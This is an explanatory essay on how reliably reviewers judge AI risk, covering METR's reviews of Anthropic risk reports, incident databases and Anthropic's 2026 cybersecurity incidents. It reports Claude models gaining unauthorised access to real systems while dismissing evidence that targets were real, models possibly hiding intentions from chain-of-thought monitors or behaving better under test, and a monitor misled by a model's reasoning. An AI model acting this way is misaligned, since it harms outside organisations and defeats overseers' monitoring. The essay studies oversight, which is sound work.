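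For the 2025 pilot, METR rated 16 of Anthropic's claims on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report or answered METR's questions. METR published only the final version, so readers can't see what most of the resolved issues were.

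In one case, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a claim about how Claude Opus 4 was trained. The model can write out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers, and Anthropic monitors this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave its bad intentions out. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

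METR also wanted to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. This was the most independent step in the process, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about interpretation. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that hiding a bad goal might be simple enough for a model to learn to do without writing anything down. If so, Anthropic's tests of the model's goals were less reassuring than they seemed. METR still considered the risk low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

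The second case was Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal bad goals, had failed to catch some mild misbehaviour, and METR suspected it had missed more. The model might also have behaved better in the tests because it recognised them as tests. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This time, METR published separate reviews of the original report and a revised one, and recommended that people read the first.

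### The missing survey answer

The May 2026 review covered a different risk, that AI could take over research and development and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated this risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

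Eleven employees chose that answer and five didn't. Anthropic contacted the five and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), however, Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

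METR (2026) described this as counting a missing response as a negative one. A medical trial would make the same mistake if it recorded a patient who dropped out as having no side effects. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 mentioned that five people had changed their answers, but only someone who could ask about the follow-up conversations could have discovered the missing answer. METR received only summaries of those conversations, so it had to trust Anthropic's account of the other four.

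METR also found a smaller transcription error. The survey question was about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but the risk report left out that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

One answer out of 16 doesn't change the total much. The survey had bigger problems:

- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. This could remove false alarms but could not reveal anyone who had wrongly chosen "unlikely".
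- All 16 people could have chosen the lowest answer while believing that the chance was 49%. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%.
- The survey's opening explained that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards lower estimates.
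- People are often wrong about how much AI affects their work. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually been 19% slower.
- The sample was small. Even if the 15 people who answered had been a random sample of staff, up to about 18% of all staff could have held the opposite view.

The interpretation would have been doubtful even with a perfect survey. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dangerously without full automation, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, since the risk report covered R&D in any field.

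| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

### Same verdict, different reasons

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the verdict if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

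Reviewers who agree about one model for different reasons may disagree about the next. Suppose two reviewers both start with a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a model can automate research. One thinks the developer's staff survey divides the odds by 11. The other thinks the survey is worthless but that months of uneventful public use divide the odds by 11. Both arrive at odds of 1 to 99, or 1%. The developer then runs the same survey on a new, unreleased model and gets the same answers. The first reviewer says 1% again, but the second says 10%, because nobody outside the company has used the new model yet.

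METR was in much the same position as the second reviewer. Its reasons for accepting the verdicts in March and May included a record of public use, which doesn't exist when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. A model that the developer keeps for itself may never have such a record.

METR's severity labels can also make Anthropic's evidence look better than it was to someone who looks only for critical issues, because the labels depend partly on what METR knew from other sources. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is serious enough to change METR's view of the main conclusion. It found no critical issues in May, but wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some issues critical.

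In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because their agreement depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it will stop holding as the models improve, which might not happen if it were based on good safeguards.

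In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk had been low. But METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, and Anthropic did not. That disagreement may matter more in practice than the agreement that the risk was low, because crossing a threshold is meant to trigger action.

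These reviews can't show how reliable the verdicts are, because both organisations gave essentially the same verdict in every review. Kappa would be undefined, as it is when two reviewers mark every transcript harmless. The organisations' ratings of individual claims are more informative.

### From "very low" to "low"

In the 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic used almost the same words for Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. In August 2026, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

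In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. Together the claims imply a "very low" risk, but Anthropic settled on "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists limitations, including that the models might be better at acting covertly or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment might appear only in certain contexts and be hard to find.

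It can be reasonable to raise a rating because of uncertainty alone. Suppose a team is 90% sure that its argument is sound and that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. If the argument is wrong, the chance is 5%. The overall chance is then:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

That is almost six times the figure the team believes is most likely. But a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the models behaved worse or the developer became less sure of its methods. Worse behavior would call for changes to the models, while less certainty about the methods would call for better tests.

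The ratings also don't all measure the same thing. The pilot covered nine pathways to catastrophe and the August report eight. The February report called this category "sabotage", while the August report called it "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and included newer models. Some of the change from "very low" to "low" could therefore be due to a change in what the reports rated.

### Whether reviewers mean the same thing by "low"

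Research on verbal probabilities suggests that two reviewers would not use such words consistently without further guidance. Sherman Kent, who led the US Central Intelligence Agency's office for intelligence estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his team agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

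Defining probability words doesn't ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for a probability below 10%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that members of the public in 24 countries tended to interpret such statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range next to the words. Specialists who assess AI risk might do better than the public, but Kent's colleagues were also specialists and still disagreed about what such words meant.

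METR's 2025 review of the pilot describes the risk from Opus 4 as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. METR probably treated the two as equivalent, which mattered little at the time. A year later, Anthropic changed its wording from "very low" to "low" to announce that the risk had increased.

Combining several verbal judgements makes the problem worse. In the August report, Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". It bases this on four arguments, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, each starting from even odds. If the four arguments rely on entirely separate evidence, their odds multiply:

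0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018, or a probability of about 2%

If they all rely on the same evidence, such as the same alignment tests, combining them leaves the result at about 20%. A reader could call either result "very unlikely", so two reviewers might agree on all five phrases and still reach results that differ tenfold.

A numerical range next to each rating would expose such differences, but it must be narrow enough to be useful, which the survey's "below 50%" was not. For catastrophic risks, it makes sense for each step on the scale to be several times larger than the one before, because the gap between 0.1% and 1% matters more than the gap between 40% and 41%. Anthropic's authors couldn't agree on a precise probability for the pilot, but they could have published the range of their individual estimates.

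### Whether METR's reviews are independent

METR reads Anthropic's conclusion before reaching its own, so its reviews are not independent dual review. For the pilot and both early 2026 reviews, it also had an internal review or a draft of one. Most of the non-public evidence comes from Anthropic, which decides what to share. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

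The two sides also influence each other's documents before publication. For the May review, METR shared its list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. It then wrote a second version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. That version has no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, because METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscount. Anyone who compared only the final documents would overestimate how much the two organisations initially agreed. METR avoided this problem by publishing both versions.

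Anthropic could veto publication of the May and October reviews, but it redacted nothing from either. It had let METR say publicly that the May review was under way, so a veto of that review would have been hard to hide. Text inside a system card can be more collaborative. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

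In the closest medical equivalent, one person extracts data from a published article and a second person verifies the work. In trials, this caught nearly as many errors as two independent extractions, but those errors could be checked against the article. The trials are much weaker evidence that verification works for verdicts, because there is nothing to check a verdict against and the first reviewer's answer may influence the second's.

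Access and conversation revealed errors that a blind reviewer would have missed. A reviewer with only the public documents could not have learned about the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning or the missing survey answer. In the October review, after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even preparing material for a reviewer can help. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, it found some that its own search had missed, and these led it to a fourth cybersecurity incident.

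This reply is convincing for raw results and transcription, and partly convincing for interpretation. It doesn't show that METR would have reached the same verdicts without knowing Anthropic's. A reviewer could have full access to the evidence and still form an independent view by recording a provisional verdict before reading the developer's.

METR's access has since increased. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and had no right to veto their published risk analysis, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026) in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. METR then made its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, instead of only checking Anthropic's claims. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted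 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently. Outsiders may therefore find it harder to check METR's conclusions, even though greater access lets METR check Anthropic more thoroughly.

Readers with no special access can still test the reasoning. Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating but rejected some of the claims behind it, including that harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Mowshowitz objected that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would have failed to detect it and so would probably not have mitigated it. Finding this weakness took only the public text. But Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's verdict first, so their agreement on the rating is again not independent.

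### Scoring many companies by the same criteria

Some groups score several developers against one list of criteria, which makes agreement easier to measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a company discloses, such as where its training data came from. For the first edition, two researchers independently scored ten companies and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 decisions, with a kappa of 0.67 (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The companies could then contest their draft scores.

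This is a good result for expert judgement, but the questions were fairly simple and about public documents. The two researchers still disagreed on about 15 of the 100 indicators for an average company. These disagreements partly cancel out in the totals, but a gap of two or three points between companies could easily depend on who did the scoring.

Letting companies contest their scores tends to make them look better, because a company has good reason to point out a disclosure that the researchers overlooked but little reason to report a point it received by mistake. Anthropic's survey follow-up also tended to favour the company, because it questioned only the unfavourable answers.

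In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The difference between IBM and the lowest scorers is far too large to be due to disagreement between scorers. The fall in the average is harder to interpret because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. To separate these effects from a real change in disclosure, they would need to score the same companies' disclosures from both years using the same indicators.

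Reviewers for the AI Safety Index make broader judgements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, collects evidence from public sources and a survey of the companies being graded. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in several areas, and the institute averages the grades. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, and the highest overall grade was a C+.

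An average grade doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A company could get a C because everyone on the panel gave it a C, or because half gave it an A and half an F. If readers had each expert's grades, they could calculate an intraclass correlation (ICC) and see whether the gap between two companies was larger than the usual gap between two experts. Companies can answer a factual error by pointing to a document, but they can't easily refute an expert's opinion that their plans for controlling future models deserve a D. If the panel changes between editions, a company's grade may also change even though its conduct hasn't, unless some experts regrade the old evidence alongside the new.

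## Classifying AI incidents

An incident record combines several judgements, and two reviewers may agree on some but not others. Suppose an AI system in a hospital recommends the wrong dose of a drug for 30 patients over two months. Nurses catch 29 of the errors, but one patient falls ill and later recovers.

| Decision | One defensible answer | Another defensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an incident? | Yes, for all 30 patients, because every error could have caused harm | Only for the patient who fell ill |
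| How many incidents are there? | One, because one fault produced every error | One per patient |
| What caused it? | The AI system's recommendation | Staff who had entered patients' weights in the wrong unit |
| How severe was it? | Serious, because someone could have died | Minor, because the patient recovered |

If a database stores only the final entry, such as "one incident, AI failure, minor", its users can't tell whether reviewers disagreed about the number of incidents, the cause or the severity. Reviewers who seem to disagree about severity may also be rating different events. If an error involves 30 patients and one gets sick, a reviewer who counts only the sick patient has less harm to consider than one who counts all 30.

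### Hard cases for database editors

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incidents that editors compile mostly from news stories, legal allegations and company disclosures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed its more than 750 incidents to find which kinds are hardest to record.

The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. It includes an entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which a definition requiring actual harm could exclude. The editors separately list "issues", which are harms that have yet to occur or that nobody has detected. The OECD calls similar cases "hazards".

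It is often unclear where one incident ends and another begins. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who received childcare benefits. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm became part of the process, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, but one entry per family would also be defensible and would greatly increase the number of incidents.

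Widely used products can fail many people in nearly the same way. Reports about several crashes of one car model may not contain enough detail to tell the crashes apart. The editors have proposed listing such cases as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, its AI system and its type of harm.

Some harms may be visible only across a whole population. YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether this directly harmed any single viewer, but the editors recorded it because of the danger to society.

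Deciding the cause is difficult because it means judging whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. News reports often omit how the system worked. Even the developer may not know, for example if a customer modified the system or somebody destroyed the logs. Annotators using the database's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy therefore mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential". They also save the relevant passage and their reasons, so a second reviewer can check the reasoning as well as the label.

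The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a separate scheme for classifying harm. It uses two annotators per incident, followed by peer review. They distinguish tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly and which often depends on social norms.

CSET repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the task. They give no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell how much variation remained.

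### Two experts and ten incidents

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses a language model to classify the database's incidents because there are too many for people to review. Publications including *Time* magazine have used its results to report on trends. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether models can classify incidents as consistently as experts.

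Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on ten incidents. They followed the same instructions as the models and were told to ignore anything they knew from other sources. They classified each incident in five ways:

- harm severity, with a separate rating for each of ten types of harm
- the system's risk level under the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable
- cause, with three ratings on matters such as whether the harm was intentional
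- risk domain, such as discrimination or malicious use, from a list of seven
- subdomain, from a list of 24

Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. The severity figure comes from 100 pairs of ratings, but these are not independent, because a misunderstanding about one incident can affect all ten of its severity ratings. The EU risk level figure comes from only ten pairs.

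The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating. MIT compared the ratings of eight models with these labels. On severity, cause and domain, several models agreed with the labels at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. On subdomain, the models that fell short of this level did so by about one incident. On EU risk level, four of the eight models had a negative kappa, which means their agreement with the labels was worse than chance.

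To improve the EU ratings, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every classification.

MIT concluded that models can approach the reliability of expert review. The pilot is too weak to establish this, partly because the comparison favoured the models. The researchers compared each human with the other human but compared each model with the consensus, which should contain fewer mistakes than one person's answers. Suppose the question is yes or no, each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time, and their discussion always produces the right answer. The reviewers initially agree on:

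0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of incidents

A model that is right 70% of the time would match the consensus 70% of the time, so it would beat the human baseline despite being less accurate than either human. A fairer test would check whether the model matches one reviewer's original answers as often as the other reviewer does.

The baseline was also low. The two people often disagreed about severity, with a kappa of 0.31, so a model that matches that level of agreement may still produce unreliable labels.

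Ten incidents are too few to show that a model is as good as the reviewers. If a model matches the consensus on seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement is 35% to 93%. MIT sensibly treated differences of one or two incidents as noise, but a test this small could also miss a considerable gap between models and experts.

Finally, the researchers tested the revised instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to revise them. Trying several versions makes a good score more likely even if none of the changes helps. If a model is right 60% of the time whatever its instructions, one version has a 17% chance of scoring at least eight out of ten. With six versions and independent results, the chance that at least one would score that well is 67%. Results from one model on the same incidents aren't independent, so the true chance is lower. The clarifications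 may also suit these ten incidents better than others. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the new instructions.

Even a small pilot can reveal a serious weakness, such as the models' confusion over EU risk levels. MIT also ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, but this measures reliability and doesn't show that its classifications were valid.

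### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counted three incidents from six test runs. Four of the runs affected the same organisation, and another affected 15 outside computer systems. A reviewer could defend that count, a count of six or more, or even a count of one, since all the runs took place in environments from the same testing partner.

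Public databases divided the events differently. The AI Incident Database lists the same company posts and news stories under at least three entries, apparently one per incident. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write summaries and explain its labels, has at least four entries that overlap:

- OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's July disclosure.
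- OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines it with incidents involving models from OpenAI and Meta.
- OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the political response.
- OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) returns to Anthropic's three incidents and adds the company's later changes.

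The entry about Congress is labelled a "hazard" on the grounds that no harm had occurred, although its summary mentions cybersecurity breaches. The label seems to be based on a news article about future dangers, not on the events. Counting only entries labelled as incidents would remove this duplicate, but for the wrong reason.

#### The missed transcripts

Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. To do this quickly, it relied on a search by AI agents, which it later disclosed had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff discovered the set in August and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026.

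The error was in the search, which left out the relevant transcripts, rather than in anyone's judgment of a transcript they had read. A second reader of the same 141,006 runs would not have found the fourth incident either. Similarly, two people screening studies for a systematic review can't assess an important study that the literature search omitted. A separately designed search, or a complete list of test environments to check the results against, would have been more useful than a second reader.

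The omission also affected outside scrutiny. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of the US Congress criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident, by the company's account, had happened in April and gone undetected for roughly three months. The fourth incident had gone undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

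The result makes it unlikely that many more such incidents remain, but it doesn't rule out a few. Four known incidents are a small test of the search. If it detected only 70% of such incidents, it would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Its designers also already knew what these four looked like. Anthropic found that one type of AI monitor would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Claude recognised that incident in the large search, but similar reasoning could make another incident look harmless.

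#### The change of explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the original three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It had told the models they had no internet access, and the models' reasoning often described the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic later changed this explanation, but not because of the missed transcripts.

Anthropic later concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, risking harm to complete a task. Anthropic reached this conclusion by reading the models' reasoning more thoroughly, analysing their internal activity and rerunning them from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

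| Model | Explanation in July | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It believed it was in a simulation, but went to lengths that were not ideal | It disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real, and in reruns it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | It stopped when it realised its target was real, which was encouraging | Stopping may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns |
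| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was the only model to continue after recognising that its target was real | It recklessly assumed the target was part of the exercise, but was much less likely to continue in reruns with clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

Anthropic's ranking of the incidents also depended on whether it was rating impact or behaviour. In July, it said the incident involving Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact. In the later assessment, it was most concerned about the behaviour of Mythos 5. Both judgements can be right, but a single severity score would have to combine them.

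Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which makes the misconfiguration a cause. The models' behaviour was also a cause if more careful models would have stopped. Reviewers would have to choose between the two if the incident record allowed only one cause.

A second reviewer might have challenged the July explanation earlier, because much of the evidence was already in the transcripts. Anthropic said it had limited its first analysis to disclose the incidents quickly. The revised explanation is also Anthropic's own, but METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic promised METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents for an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations could extend. METR had apparently not published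 its findings by early December 2026.

### METR's scales for overreach and deception

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. When METR collected incidents for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, it used two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives using resources an agent wasn't meant to have as an example of overreach, and lying to users as an example of deception.

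Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within their task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or shutdown. These descriptions give raters something more definite to look for than a word such as "serious". Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier by how hard the overreach would have been for a human to achieve and how hard the deception would have been to discover.

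METR describes this step as the work of one grader and mentions no duplicate ratings or agreement statistic. It published the rubric, the prompts and the score for each incident, so another team could rate the incidents again. A different grader would be especially useful for the seven incidents from the Opus 4.7 system card, because the model may have been judging its own behaviour.

Raters would likely disagree over the word "knowingly" in the definition of overreach. A rater might have given Mythos 5 a low score based on Anthropic's July explanation that the model believed its targets were simulated. The later analysis could justify a much higher score for the same actions. A second rater who read only the July explanation would probably have repeated the first rater's mistake.

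The 44 incidents aren't a representative sample. METR chose 18 from its own tests after a quick review of the cheating it had found, which included more than 100 successful attempts. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic may account for so many only because it publishes more examples.

METR found no case where an agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. That is encouraging, but an incident would be less likely to appear in such a collection if the agent had erased the evidence.

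### Preventable deaths in hospitals

Doctors face a similar problem when they judge whether better care would have saved a patient who died in hospital. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001), 14 trained doctors conducted 383 reviews of 111 deaths at US veterans' hospitals. They rated about 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable.

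The doctors' reliability was only 0.34 for two reviewers, which implies about 0.20 for one by the Spearman–Brown formula. They had patients' medical records, whereas people who classify AI incidents often have only news reports.

The doctors also estimated each patient's chance of survival with the best possible care. On average, they thought 6% of the patients would have left hospital alive. Hayward and Hofer then adjusted for the variation and skew in the reviews and counted only patients who would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health. The estimate fell to 0.5%, partly because of this stricter definition of survival, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of combining reviews.

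Averaging several reviews tends to lower the count of rare, severe cases because one reviewer's unusually high rating has less influence. For example, suppose the true severity of AI incidents follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each reviewer adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, and an incident counts as "serious" if its score is at least 2 points above the mean.

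| Basis for the score | "Serious" incidents per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 79 |
| Average of four reviewers | 37 |
| True severity | 23 |

At least 56 of the 79 incidents that the single reviewer rated serious would really be milder. Errors push more incidents above the cutoff than below it because there are many more mild incidents than serious ones, even though the reviewer doesn't exaggerate on average. If a database switched from one reviewer to the average of four, its count of serious incidents would fall by about half, even if the incidents were the same.

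Rating several types of harm can create the same problem if a database uses the highest rating as the overall severity. Suppose a reviewer rates ten types of harm, as in the MIT pilot, and each rating has an independent 5% chance of being too high. The chance that at least one is too high is then about 40%.

### Trend counts and legal thresholds

A single severity label can also understate a real trend. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents are truly serious in one year and 40 of 1,000 in the next. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would label 65 as serious in the first year and 80 in the second. The reported number would rise by only 23%, although the true number doubled.

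A slight change in the reviewer's standards could reverse the trend. If the reviewer's specificity rose to 97% in the second year while sensitivity stayed the same, the reported number would fall from 65 to 61.

The number of incidents counted in each period also depends on how hard people look for them and which date they record. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. A chart by date of disclosure would show a cluster in summer 2026. Charting by date of occurrence would spread the incidents over earlier months, and the chart would have needed correcting when the January case emerged.

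Legal thresholds create a different difficulty because each decision is about one incident. As Paeth and colleagues note, the EU AI Act requires developers and deployers to report "serious" incidents to national authorities. The law defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Reviewers can easily agree that someone has died but may disagree about whether the AI system led to the death or whether property damage was serious.

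The agreement on EU risk level in the MIT pilot doesn't show how well reviewers would apply this threshold. Risk level describes the AI system and its use, while the reporting duty depends on what happened. A high-risk system can cause either a trivial error or a death.

A reviewer with random errors will call an incident exactly at the threshold serious about half the time, and there is no large total in which those errors could cancel out. A consistently lenient reviewer could keep most borderline cases from reaching the regulator. The regulator would then see fewer reports and might conclude that serious incidents were becoming rarer. To check this, it would need a sample of the incidents that companies decided not to report, with the original evidence as well as the severity label.

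## Choosing a second reader and settling disagreements

A team with time for extra review has to decide who should do it, how much they should read, and how to settle disagreements with the first reader. These choices depend on each other, because a second reader who notices what the first one missed adds nothing if the rule for settling disagreements discards those findings.

### Who should read second

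A less accurate second reader can be more useful than a more accurate one if their misses differ from the first reader's. Suppose the first reader misses 13 harmful transcripts. A colleague with the same training is just as accurate overall but recognises only 5 of the 13, because the others use a trick neither has learned to notice. A language model that catches only 60% of harmful transcripts, but whose misses are unrelated to the first reader's, would find about 8 of them.

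*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The system flagged 25% of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after human readers have cleared the mammogram.

A model that disagrees with people isn't necessarily useful, since a reader who flagged items at random would also disagree with everyone. In *Methodological insights into ChatGPT’s screening performance in systematic reviews*, an early test, two experts had a kappa of 0.79 with each other, while ChatGPT's kappa with each of five people was between 0.20 and 0.30. A team can't tell from those figures whether ChatGPT found anything the people had missed. It has to check the items that only the model flagged.

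### Models that screen literature beside a person

Researchers have tested models as second readers most thoroughly in literature screening. In 2025, *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reported results for six models on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 records, the highest sensitivity was 100% for models and 77.5% for humans. On 119,695 records from full literature searches, the best combinations of model and prompt found 76% to 100% of the relevant studies, but at most about 10% of the records they flagged were relevant. Pairing a model with a person or another model raised this to 14.5% at best, so someone would still have to read about seven flagged records for each relevant one.

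Sensitivity also depends on the model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) tested three models on five reviews. When screening abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. All three models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

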